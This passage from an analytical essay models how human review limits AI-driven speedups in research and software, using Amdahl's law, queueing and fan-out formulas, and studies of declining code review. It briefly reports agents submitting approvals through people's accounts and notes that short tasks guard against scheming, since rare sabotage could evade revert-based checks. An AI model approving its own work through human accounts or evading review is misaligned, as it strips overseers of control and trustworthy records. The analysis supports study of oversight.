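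output = (w × H^ρ + (1 − w) × A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here H is the amount of human work, A is the amount of AI work and w is the weight of the human part. Suppose w is 0.25, both inputs start at 1, and AI work increases while human work stays where it is:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the AI work | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
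| 0.61 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 6.9 | No limit |

At an elasticity of one half, the formula reduces to 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10), which is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 0.25. At an elasticity of one, it becomes ten to the power 0.75. There is then no ceiling, but returns diminish quickly, so a hundred times the AI work gives 32 times the output.

The match with Amdahl's law at an elasticity of one half is only algebraic. Amdahl's case requires the two parts of the work in fixed proportions, which means an elasticity of zero. It still speeds up because the time saved on one part goes into the other. In the table the human contribution never grows, so if the proportions are fixed, extra AI work achieves nothing.

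Tadepalli's model of AI research lets people move in this way. AI can do a share α of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest. With L researchers and unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With an elasticity of zero, the ceiling is L divided by the human-only share, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61. If a quarter of the tasks are human-only, that raises the ceiling from four times the original capacity to about 35 times. Halving the human-only share with this elasticity raises the ceiling nearly sixfold instead of twofold. If the elasticity is about right, progress in what models can do matters far more than Amdahl's law suggests.

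But in this model, the tasks that AI takes over need no human handling, so its ceilings are too high for a chain of short tasks. Suppose the researcher asks the AI to try ten versions of her training change so that she doesn't have to work out which is most promising. This replaces some of her thinking with AI work, but if she then has to specify and review ten experiments, it also adds human work. Trying all ten helps only if one request can cover them and the results come back in a form she can check about as quickly as a single result.

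Evidence on the elasticity is thin. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer it from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that they divide their time sensibly. If code and other research work were strict complements, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code, because researchers could at most have doubled their other work and code would have grown in proportion. The eightfold increase rules this out. An elasticity of 0.5 would require coding to be 23 times as fast and to take up only 17% of researchers' time. Lower elasticities would require even more extreme changes, so Kwa thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5. He also estimates that researchers' overall output rose about 2.8-fold, a figure that hardly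 changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

All of that takes the eightfold increase in code at face value. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people now request code they would never have bothered to write, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. After considering such problems, Kwa gives a central estimate closer to 2.5-fold, and his colleague Nate Rush also suggested that the real increase might be nearer 2.5 than eight. Putting 2.5 into Kwa's equations, with the same limit of 23 on coding speed, lowers the minimum elasticity from 0.5 to about 0.1, which greatly weakens the case against strict complements. Even the full eightfold increase would only show that more code can partly replace other research work, not that more AI output can replace the review of AI output.

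### Larger projects in the same time

Gustafson's objection to fixed ceilings was that people who get a faster machine give it a bigger job. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long one processor would need for the enlarged job. If s′ is the serial share of the time on a machine with N processors, then

scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s′

On this measure, three programs at Sandia ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors. Their serial fractions were between 0.4% and 0.8%. At those fractions, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only about 110 to 200 for a job of fixed size.

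The two formulas agree as long as Amdahl's serial fraction is a share of the job's running time on one processor. In an example from *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, serial work takes up 60% of the running time on ten processors, and Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6. The same serial work takes up 13% of the running time on one processor, and Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6 with that figure.

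What matters is whether the serial part grows with the job. As HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes, Gustafson's version assumes that it doesn't, or that it grows slowly enough to ignore. Loading a program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one. Handling time usually behaves differently. Suppose a project includes two hours of human work that happen once, whatever its size, and the rest goes to an AI in two-hour tasks that each need half an hour of handling:

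| Delegated work | Time by hand | Human time with AI | Speedup | Speedup if handling stayed at two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 hours | 82 hours | 22 hours | 3.7 | 20.5 |
| 800 hours | 802 hours | 202 hours | 4.0 | 200.5 |

As projects grow, the two hours of opening work become a smaller share of the total, and the speedup approaches 4 but never reaches it. The gains would keep growing as they did at Sandia only if the amount of handling stayed the same.

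The time a person spends checking sometimes barely grows with the project. If the researcher tests her two models on 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, she can still check how the AI sorted the replies by reading a random sample of 100. If all 100 are right, she can be 95% confident that the AI sorted fewer than about 3% of the replies wrongly, however large the batch. Liang's third assumption, that a person must inspect a fixed fraction of the output, therefore fails when the output consists of many repetitions of one operation. Sampling is much less useful for catching a single error in the script, such as one that leaks test questions into the training data.

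A person can therefore scale up a project made of repetitions much further than one made of different experiments. Liang similarly accepts that agents let people tackle more routine problems in the same time, but denies that this speeds up exploration.

### The argument over AI 2027

The best-known dispute about Amdahl's law in AI research concerned far larger speedups than these. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters released in April 2025, described how AI might automate its own development. By their median estimates, building an AI much better than people at every cognitive task would take well over a century of human work. They compressed this into a few years by assuming that AI would make AI research five times as fast once it surpassed the best human programmers, 25 times as fast once it surpassed the best AI researchers, and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

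Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that speedups of this size require AI to accelerate almost every part of the work. Building a model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, testing for safety and much else. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI doesn't speed up ten of them. At least 1% of the work then takes as long as before, so the whole project can speed up at most a hundredfold.

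The forecasters had already argued that AI could more than double the pace of research by choosing much better experiments, even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but better choices reduce that amount. Newman answered that good choices cannot make up for every bottleneck, and that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire well after learning to carry them out. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, instead expected AI to master programming tasks that take people months at around the same time as vaguer skills, because long programming tasks also involve many vague decisions.

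One commenter argued that the same law allows a large speedup even if AI is worse than people at most activities. In the commenter's example, 200 activities run in parallel, and people would need one year for each of the first 199 and a hundred years for the last. An AI half as good as people at the 199 but a hundred times better at the last would finish in two years instead of a hundred. Newman replied that AI research has no single activity like the last one.

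Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" can, by definition, do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster, so it has no weak activity to hold it back. This changed Newman's mind, and Newman agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. They still disagreed about how long AI would take to reach the milestones and how much it would speed up research before then.

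Greenblatt's reply depends on AI eventually taking over every activity, so it doesn't apply when someone keeps tasks short on purpose. If a person must specify, review and integrate each half-hour task, people will keep doing some of the activities indefinitely, and Newman's arithmetic will apply however capable the models become.

The forecasters' argument about better experiments does apply here. If a model's suggestions let the researcher answer her question with five experiments instead of ten, she finishes in half the time, even though she handles each one as slowly as before. This works only if she can recognise a good suggestion, the same condition Carlsmith set for reaching distant goals through short steps.

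### Limits that do not come from people

Greenblatt thought computing power was the more serious obstacle to very large speedups. The overnight training run in the false-answers project was a small example, and reducing the researcher's handling time would not have shortened it.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so adding computers allows more experiments to run at once but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Shortening each run takes technical advances such as faster chips. Similarly, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and build on the results. Trammell suggests that models of research should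 include a separate limit on how much work can usefully go on at once, and notes that hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit.

A shortage of computing power also limits what faster researchers can achieve. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates the pace of AI research as staff speed to the power 0.55, times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If everyone worked four times as fast with the same computers, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Larger training runs account for roughly a third of AI progress and would not speed up, so AI progress overall would be about 1.75 times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents. A staff exponent of 0.3 would lower the research speedup from 2.15 to 1.5, and an exponent of 0.7 would raise it to 2.6.

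Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken alone, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other. But the models also grew, which made experiments near the size of the largest ones more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero. They had only 27 data points, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. It is unclear from the data which estimate is right.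 If the second one is, experiments could limit a project well before the integrator's attention does.

Tadepalli treats computing power as the supply of AI workers. In simulations with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, AI progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. In 80%, the amount of AI labour each unit of computing power could provide was a tighter constraint than the tasks only people could do. But the simulations assume that those tasks dwindle as fast as longer time horizons suggest. A rule that kept the human-only share from shrinking would by itself prevent lasting acceleration in the model. The simulations also leave out the computing power that experiments need.

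Outside computer science, institutional delays and biological processes can take up most of a project's time. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman (2026) lists the delays in biomedical research: 12 to 18 months from grant application to award, months more for ethics approvals and data agreements, and years to recruit patients or get a paper through peer review. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

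Money and planning can shorten some of these delays. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours because it built its own animal facility, obtained approvals in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. AI research has fewer such delays, but a commenter on Newman's post listed several that better models alone would not remove: reserving thousands of processors from cloud companies, bringing more electricity to a building, and finding and replacing parts that fail during a training run.

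## Waiting for review, switching between agents and coordinating several people

Handling time doesn't include the time a finished result waits for the integrator. If she also reviews other people's projects or runs several agents at once, that wait can be many times longer than the review.

### The queue for a busy reviewer

Suppose one person reviews AI output for several projects. Results arrive at random times, some take longer to review than others, and she works through them in the order they came. The simplest model of such a queue gives

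mean wait = busy share / (1 − busy share) × mean review time

where the busy share is the fraction of her working time that she spends reviewing. If a review takes 15 minutes on average, the waits are:

| Busy share | Mean wait for one result | Total wait for ten dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 70% | 35 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 90% | 2.25 hours | 22.5 hours |
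| 95% | 4.75 hours | 47.5 hours |

When the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average result waits four times as long as its review takes. Results sometimes arrive in clumps, and she can't use earlier free time to review them. The busier she is, the longer she takes to clear a clump, and the more likely it is that another will arrive before she finishes.

The last column is for a chain in which each task needs the result of the one before. The ten reviews take 2.5 hours in total. If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the tasks also spend 47.5 hours waiting for her, or almost six eight-hour days. Ten independent tasks can wait together. If their results join the queue at the same moment, she reaches the first after an average of 4.75 hours and finishes the last 2.5 hours later, so the batch takes 7.25 hours instead of the chain's 50. She may also save some handling time, since she has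 to recall the project only once.

Cutting work into shorter tasks can lengthen the waits for review far more than it lengthens the reviewer's handling time. For example, suppose an integrator handles tasks for several projects and spends the illustrative 12 minutes per task plus nine minutes per hour of task length. If two-hour tasks keep her busy 40% of the time, each waits an average of 20 minutes. The same work in half-hour tasks needs 2.2 times as much handling, so she is busy 88% of the time and each task waits about two hours. If the four half-hour tasks that replace a two-hour task depend on each other, they wait about eight hours in total instead of 20 minutes. The increase is smaller if she has more spare time. If the two-hour tasks had kept her busy only 10% of the time, the total wait would have risen from about three minutes to 19.

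Real queues may be less random than this one. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the average wait would be half as long. A reviewer can also review an urgent project first, which makes the others wait longer, or have an AI check the work before she does.

The model also assumes that she can keep up. If results arrive faster than she can review them, the queue keeps growing until someone limits what comes in, so there is no stable average wait. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's essay, describes this happening in open-source software. The OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests, and in projects like it some changes wait so long that they no longer fit the current code. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

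### How many agents one person can run

An integrator who starts her own agents can keep the queue short by starting fewer of them. Researchers who studied how many robots one person can control developed a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use *neglect time* for how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once:

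fan-out = neglect time / human time per robot + 1

The division gives the number of other robots she can attend to while the first one works, and adding 1 counts the first robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used a similar approach to study how a robot's autonomy and its controls affect the time a person has free for other robots.

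An AI ten times as fast as a person finishes a two-hour task in 12 minutes. The integrator spends 30 minutes on each task, so the fan-out is 1.4. A single agent keeps her busy for 30 of every 42 minutes. With two agents she is always busy and finishes a task every 30 minutes, her maximum rate, but each result waits 18 minutes for her. Adding more agents doesn't increase the number of tasks she finishes, and it lengthens the wait to 48 minutes with three agents and 108 minutes with five.

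Fan-out is closely related to the ceiling on the speedup. If the AI is s times as fast as a person, then

fan-out = 1 + ceiling / s

One person can therefore keep two agents working all the time only if the ceiling is at least as high as the AI's speed. The table shows how this changes with the task and the AI:

| Task length and AI speed | AI's time | Handling time | Fan-out | Hours of work per hour of attention |
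|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, 10 times human speed | 3 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Two hours, 10 times | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Two hours, 100 times | 1.2 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.04 | 4.0 |
| Two hours, 2 times | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Eight hours, 10 times | 48 minutes | 84 minutes | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Eight hours, 10 times, with a third of the checking per hour | 48 minutes | 36 minutes | 2.3 | 13.3 |

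A slower AI allows a higher fan-out, but the integrator gets no more done per hour of attention and each task takes longer. Olsen and Goodrich warned that an engineer could raise a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down. Longer independent runs are more useful, but they also take the integrator more time to handle. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than its independence saves. At ten times human speed, the fan-out stays below 1.7 however long the tasks are, unless the integrator can check each hour of work faster.

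In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots. Groups of eight people raced for prize money to find ten targets in mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the experimenters counted how many were active on average. The average was 1.46 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.11 for robots that planned a way around them. The better robots worked longer between commands, while the human effort each one needed stayed about the same. Slowing the robots down also raised the average. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, it rose from 1.62 at the highest speed to 4.44 at a fifth of that speed.

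The task can also limit how many robots are useful. In early trials, Olsen and Wood started all the robots in one corner of the maze, where they got in each other's way, and the fan-out was low. A research project with only two independent questions has a similar limit, however many agents are available.

Even without such crowding, the formula gives only an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, note that a vehicle may have to wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add these waits to the human time in the formula. In their simulation, one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even in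 a highly automated system that needed operators only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. If the integrator took an average of ten minutes to notice a finished two-hour task, her fan-out would drop from 1.4 to 1.3.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. One agent doing two-hour tasks already keeps the integrator busy 71% of the time.

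Trust also affects how many agents one person can manage. Olsen and Wood found that people often redirected a robot before it got stuck, because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust it to cope. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An integrator who checks an agent every five minutes has little time for a second one, even if the first could have worked alone for an hour.

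### What switching costs

Running a second agent helps only if switching between agents takes the integrator less time than waiting for the AI to finish. Suppose she needs five minutes at each switch to recall what the other agent was doing and why. With two agents, she then finishes a two-hour task every 35 minutes, compared with 30 if switching took no time and 42 with one agent. If each switch took longer than the 12 minutes the AI needs for the task, she would do better to wait. The AI needs only three minutes for a half-hour task, so a switch would have to take less than that. People who keep tasks short therefore have the least to gain from running agents side by side.

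Olsen and Wood's experiment gives a rough idea of how much extra effort this takes. When they slowed the bouncing robots down, each person kept more of them active, and the human effort per robot rose by 39%, although the robots and their controls were otherwise the same. They attribute the increase to monitoring and switching, but their measure of effort can't separate the two. Using a smaller display that forced people to scroll also raised effort per robot, by 25% to 46%.

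Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. The developers usually started another agent to fill the time while the first one worked, but then often didn't notice when an agent had stopped to ask a question or had run into an error. One developer returned to the first window and could no longer remember what instructions the agent there had received. Another found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of the same codebase, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have. Tasks that don't overlap are much easier to run in parallel, and one developer had given small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

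In a second study, Long and colleagues tested whether better software could reduce this work. Beforehand, 14 of the 16 developers said they found switching mentally taxing. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks on one app with ordinary coding agents, and 20 minutes to complete six on another app with an added supervision tool. The tool planned which tasks could run at the same time, kept notes on each agent and flagged agents that needed attention. With it, the developers ran an average of 3.25 agents at their peak instead of 2.31 and completed 63% more tasks per minute. But they didn't have to review or merge any code, so the experiment left out much of the work of handling agents. The tool also didn't make them feel significantly more in control of the agents.

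*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers that suggests a similar limit outside programming. Fortune (2026) reports that people who used up to three AI tools said their productivity had increased, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. According to The Decoder, workers who had to oversee AI closely reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload. These results are self-reported, and using four AI tools is different from supervising four agents. To include switching in the speedup calculation, someone would have to measure how many minutes each switch adds to the time a person spends handling a real research task.

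### How many agents people do run

Outside the AI companies, most people run one or two agents at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use OpenAI's Codex. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the week before June 11, 2026, 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI staff, only 11% never had two working at once, and 29% had five or more.

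Those figures are peaks, and two agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Running several agents at once takes up a much smaller share of people's time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It found that more than one agent was active for just 6.1% of total active time. Over the 30 days, 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once, and only 4.7% ever ran four or more. The data don't show whether people lacked the attention for more agents or had no use for them.

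On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had agents working for a combined 2.5 hours, but at the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. If the agents worked at ten times human speed, 71 hours would correspond to 710 hours of human work. Checking that work at the illustrative rate of nine minutes per hour would take 106 hours a day, which nobody could do. Either these users check much less of the work, or their agents spend much of the time on things that need little checking, such as waiting for a test to finish.

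Among the seven METR staff whose coding sessions METR (2026) analysed, running more agents was associated with larger time savings. Estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest savings ran 2.32 agents on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR can't tell whether the extra agents caused the difference, and it suspects that some of the additional tasks were less valuable.

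### Adding more people

If one reviewer can't keep up, a team can add another. Suppose two people share a queue of 15-minute reviews and each is busy 80% of the time. The average wait is 27 minutes, compared with an hour for one equally busy reviewer, because a result has to wait only when both are busy. If each is busy 95% of the time, the wait is 2.3 hours instead of 4.75. But both reviewers have to know every project well enough to judge its results, and keeping each other informed takes time.

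Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, made this problem famous in 1975. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from people who are already behind, and the number of pairs who may have to talk grows much faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 190 among 20.

Liang applies this to teams in which everyone works with AI agents. Each of a project's E decisions requires h units of human work, and n people share the total equally. Each person also spends k units of time on coordination for every member of the team. The project then takes

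elapsed time = hE/n + kn

A larger team reduces the first term and increases the second. Elapsed time is shortest when the two are equal, which gives

best team size = √(hE/k)

Without AI, Liang sets h at 1 and k at 0.5. With AI, h falls in proportion to each person's throughput, and k rises by 0.1 for each multiple of throughput, because colleagues have more output to integrate. For a project of 5,000 decisions, the results are:

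| Throughput per person | Human work per decision, h | Coordination, k | Best team size | Elapsed time | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 | 5,000 |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 | 2,000 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 | 1,000 |

In these numbers, the best team gets smaller mostly because there is less human work to share, although Liang explains it mainly by the growing burden of coordination. If h fell to 0.1 and k stayed at 0.5, the best team size would drop from 100 to 32. The greater coordination burden accounts only for the further drop from 32 to 18.

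Coordination has a much larger effect on the speedup. With tenfold throughput, someone working alone finishes the project about ten times as fast as without AI, but the best team with AI finishes only 1.8 times as fast as the best team without it. If k had stayed at 0.5, the team would have been 3.2 times as fast. Because k rises as h falls, further gains in throughput would hardly help, and the team's speedup can never exceed 2.2. Total human time still falls tenfold, so AI in this model reduces human time far more than calendar time.

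That limit of 2.2 depends on the assumption that integration work grows in proportion to what the agents produce. Liang gives no measurement to support this or the figure of 0.1. The assumption is plausible for a team whose agents all change the same codebase, but less so for people who run separate experiments and share only their conclusions. If one of them uses AI to test ten times as many settings, her colleagues may still have only one finding to take in.

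The best team size would grow instead if AI reduced coordination by a larger factor than it reduced the human work on each decision. With tenfold throughput, k would have to fall below 0.05, which might happen if AI kept everyone up to date and resolved conflicts between their changes. Larger projects would also justify larger teams. With Liang's values for tenfold throughput, the best team size for a project 30 times as large would be 100 people.

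Liang's model can also be used to compare short tasks with long ones, if each person's throughput is set to the speedup ceiling from the handling-time model, which is 1.8 for half-hour tasks and 5.7 for eight-hour tasks. The best team for half-hour tasks then has 64 people and takes 87 units of time, while the best team for eight-hour tasks has 29 people and takes 61. Someone working alone would be about three times as fast with the longer tasks, but the best team would be only 1.4 times as fast. An organisation that limits its agents to half-hour tasks could therefore recover much of the lost calendar time by hiring, though it would use about three times as much human time.

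Hiring helps this much only when people can divide the work. If each task depends on the result of the one before it, 64 people can't start on 64 tasks at once. A second reviewer may shorten the wait before each review, but the reviews still have to happen one after another.

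## What happened to review when AI wrote most of the code

A team that can't review AI output as fast as it arrives can add reviewers, limit what the AI produces, or review less. Software companies have faced this choice since AI began writing most of their code, and the one researchers have documented best mostly chose to review less.

### Why the best evidence comes from software

Software tools log almost every step of a developer's work. A developer saves related edits as a *commit*, then submits one or more commits as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Later, someone packages the merged changes as a *release* for users. Each step has a date and an author, so researchers can see where AI speeds up the work and where the gain disappears. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, chose to study software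 partly for this reason.

These records still leave out the handling time a developer spends writing the request to the AI and, often, checking the result before a colleague starts reviewing it.

Software also has safeguards that research often lacks. Automated tests can check a change within minutes, users complain when something breaks, and developers can undo a bad change. In the false-answers project, nothing comparable would have revealed that the training data contained test questions. A level of review that is adequate for software may therefore be too low for research.

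### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month and paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

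The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 109% increase. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more.

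The difference between 1.46 and 2.09 comes from changes that affected the whole company at once. Some of those changes may also be due to AI, since the models improved for everyone in the same months. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other statistical methods range from 14% to 42%, and the lowest are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The company had generous budgets and many new codebases, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They found no clear gain in repositories created before 2022.

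The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. At April 2026 levels of use, AI was associated with 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These results make it unlikely that developers merely gamed the measure, though nobody measured how useful the additional changes were.

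### How the company kept up with review

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 pull requests at the start:

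| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| AI review, with or without a human one | 19 | 260 |

Reviews with a written comment increased about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI hardly changed how much commented review each person did, which matches the assumption in Amdahl's law that the serial part of the work does not speed up.

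If the company had required written comments on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers could not have written more than they did, it could have handled about 167 pull requests instead of 310. Just over two thirds of the growth in volume therefore depended on lowering that standard or finding more time for review. The data don't show whether reviewers had more time.

AI-authored changes also took longer to get through human review. He and colleagues compared them with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so extra fixes probably didn't cause the delay. The AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways that their size doesn't capture.

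Delays across the company followed the same course as the volume of work. The time within which 90% of pull requests went from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The overall time fell because fewer changes went through this slower kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval. This is the expected result when pull requests arrive faster than reviewers can clear them and people have a way to bypass the queue.

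### Did the missing reviews matter?

The company may have bypassed a useful check because it was too slow, in which case the harm will appear later. Or much of its human review may have been unnecessary, so dropping it did little harm. The main evidence for the second explanation is that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and AI adoption did not raise the share of a developer's own pull requests that were reverts.

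He and colleagues also checked how often developers opened a bug fix within a week of merging a change. Developers did this 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusually large share of their time on repairs.

Even before the target, human reviewers approved half of all pull requests without writing a comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading or be a formality. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human approval with an automatic check by AI agents. The check would cover tests, security and style, and record the agents' reasoning. People would step in when the agents are uncertain or the stakes are high. Some of the developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026)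 already trust AI review to catch many small defects, which lets them concentrate on higher-level concerns. But the same study found that AI-written code also gives reviewers more to do, which makes it harder to focus on those concerns.

Reverts are a weak measure of what review achieves, because somebody has to notice a problem before undoing the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower, and 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had fixed anything. People are unlikely to revert a change that does no visible damage, even if it doesn't work as described.

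*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists purposes of review besides finding defects: sharing knowledge, training newcomers and keeping a team aware of what its members are doing. A team that gives these up may not run into trouble until it has to change code that nobody understands. *The Final Bottleneck* adds that as long as people are accountable for software, they need to understand what the machine has produced.

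The two explanations are compatible. Commented review clearly didn't keep up with the volume, and some of the reviews that disappeared may have been worth little. The company's figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about maintainability or faults that surface years later. A company could separate the explanations by exempting randomly chosen changes from human review and comparing their defects with those of reviewed changes over a longer period.

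The revert rate is even less reassuring for someone who keeps tasks short to guard against scheming. It mostly reflects ordinary mistakes, which are frequent and often visible. Deliberate sabotage could be rare and designed to escape notice, so a company could stop checking for it without its revert rate changing.

The record of who reviewed a change can be misleading. *Who Approved This?* (2026) found that agents at a financial technology start-up had submitted approvals through people's accounts, including all 88 approvals from the company lead's account on the engineers' own pull requests. An engineer there said that he uses agents to review agents' work but checks the findings again himself. He once found a test that failed in three of five runs on his computer, although the automatic checks had passed. He also approved two changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure,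 but the platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

### How people review agents in open source

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular open-source projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. People visibly took part in the other 16%.

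The low overall rate of human participation seems to depend a good deal on which projects use agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the rate was almost the same, at 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's. Maintainers may also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the low rate doesn't show that people are less careful with AI-written code.

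In those projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. Such a comment is both review and specification, because it points out a fault and assigns the next short task. The remaining comments include brief approvals as well as detailed criticism, so counting them would still not show how many reviews were careful.

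Agarwal and colleagues found that human review increased over time in open-source projects, the opposite of what happened at the company. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. People may have trusted agents too readily at first and then become more careful.

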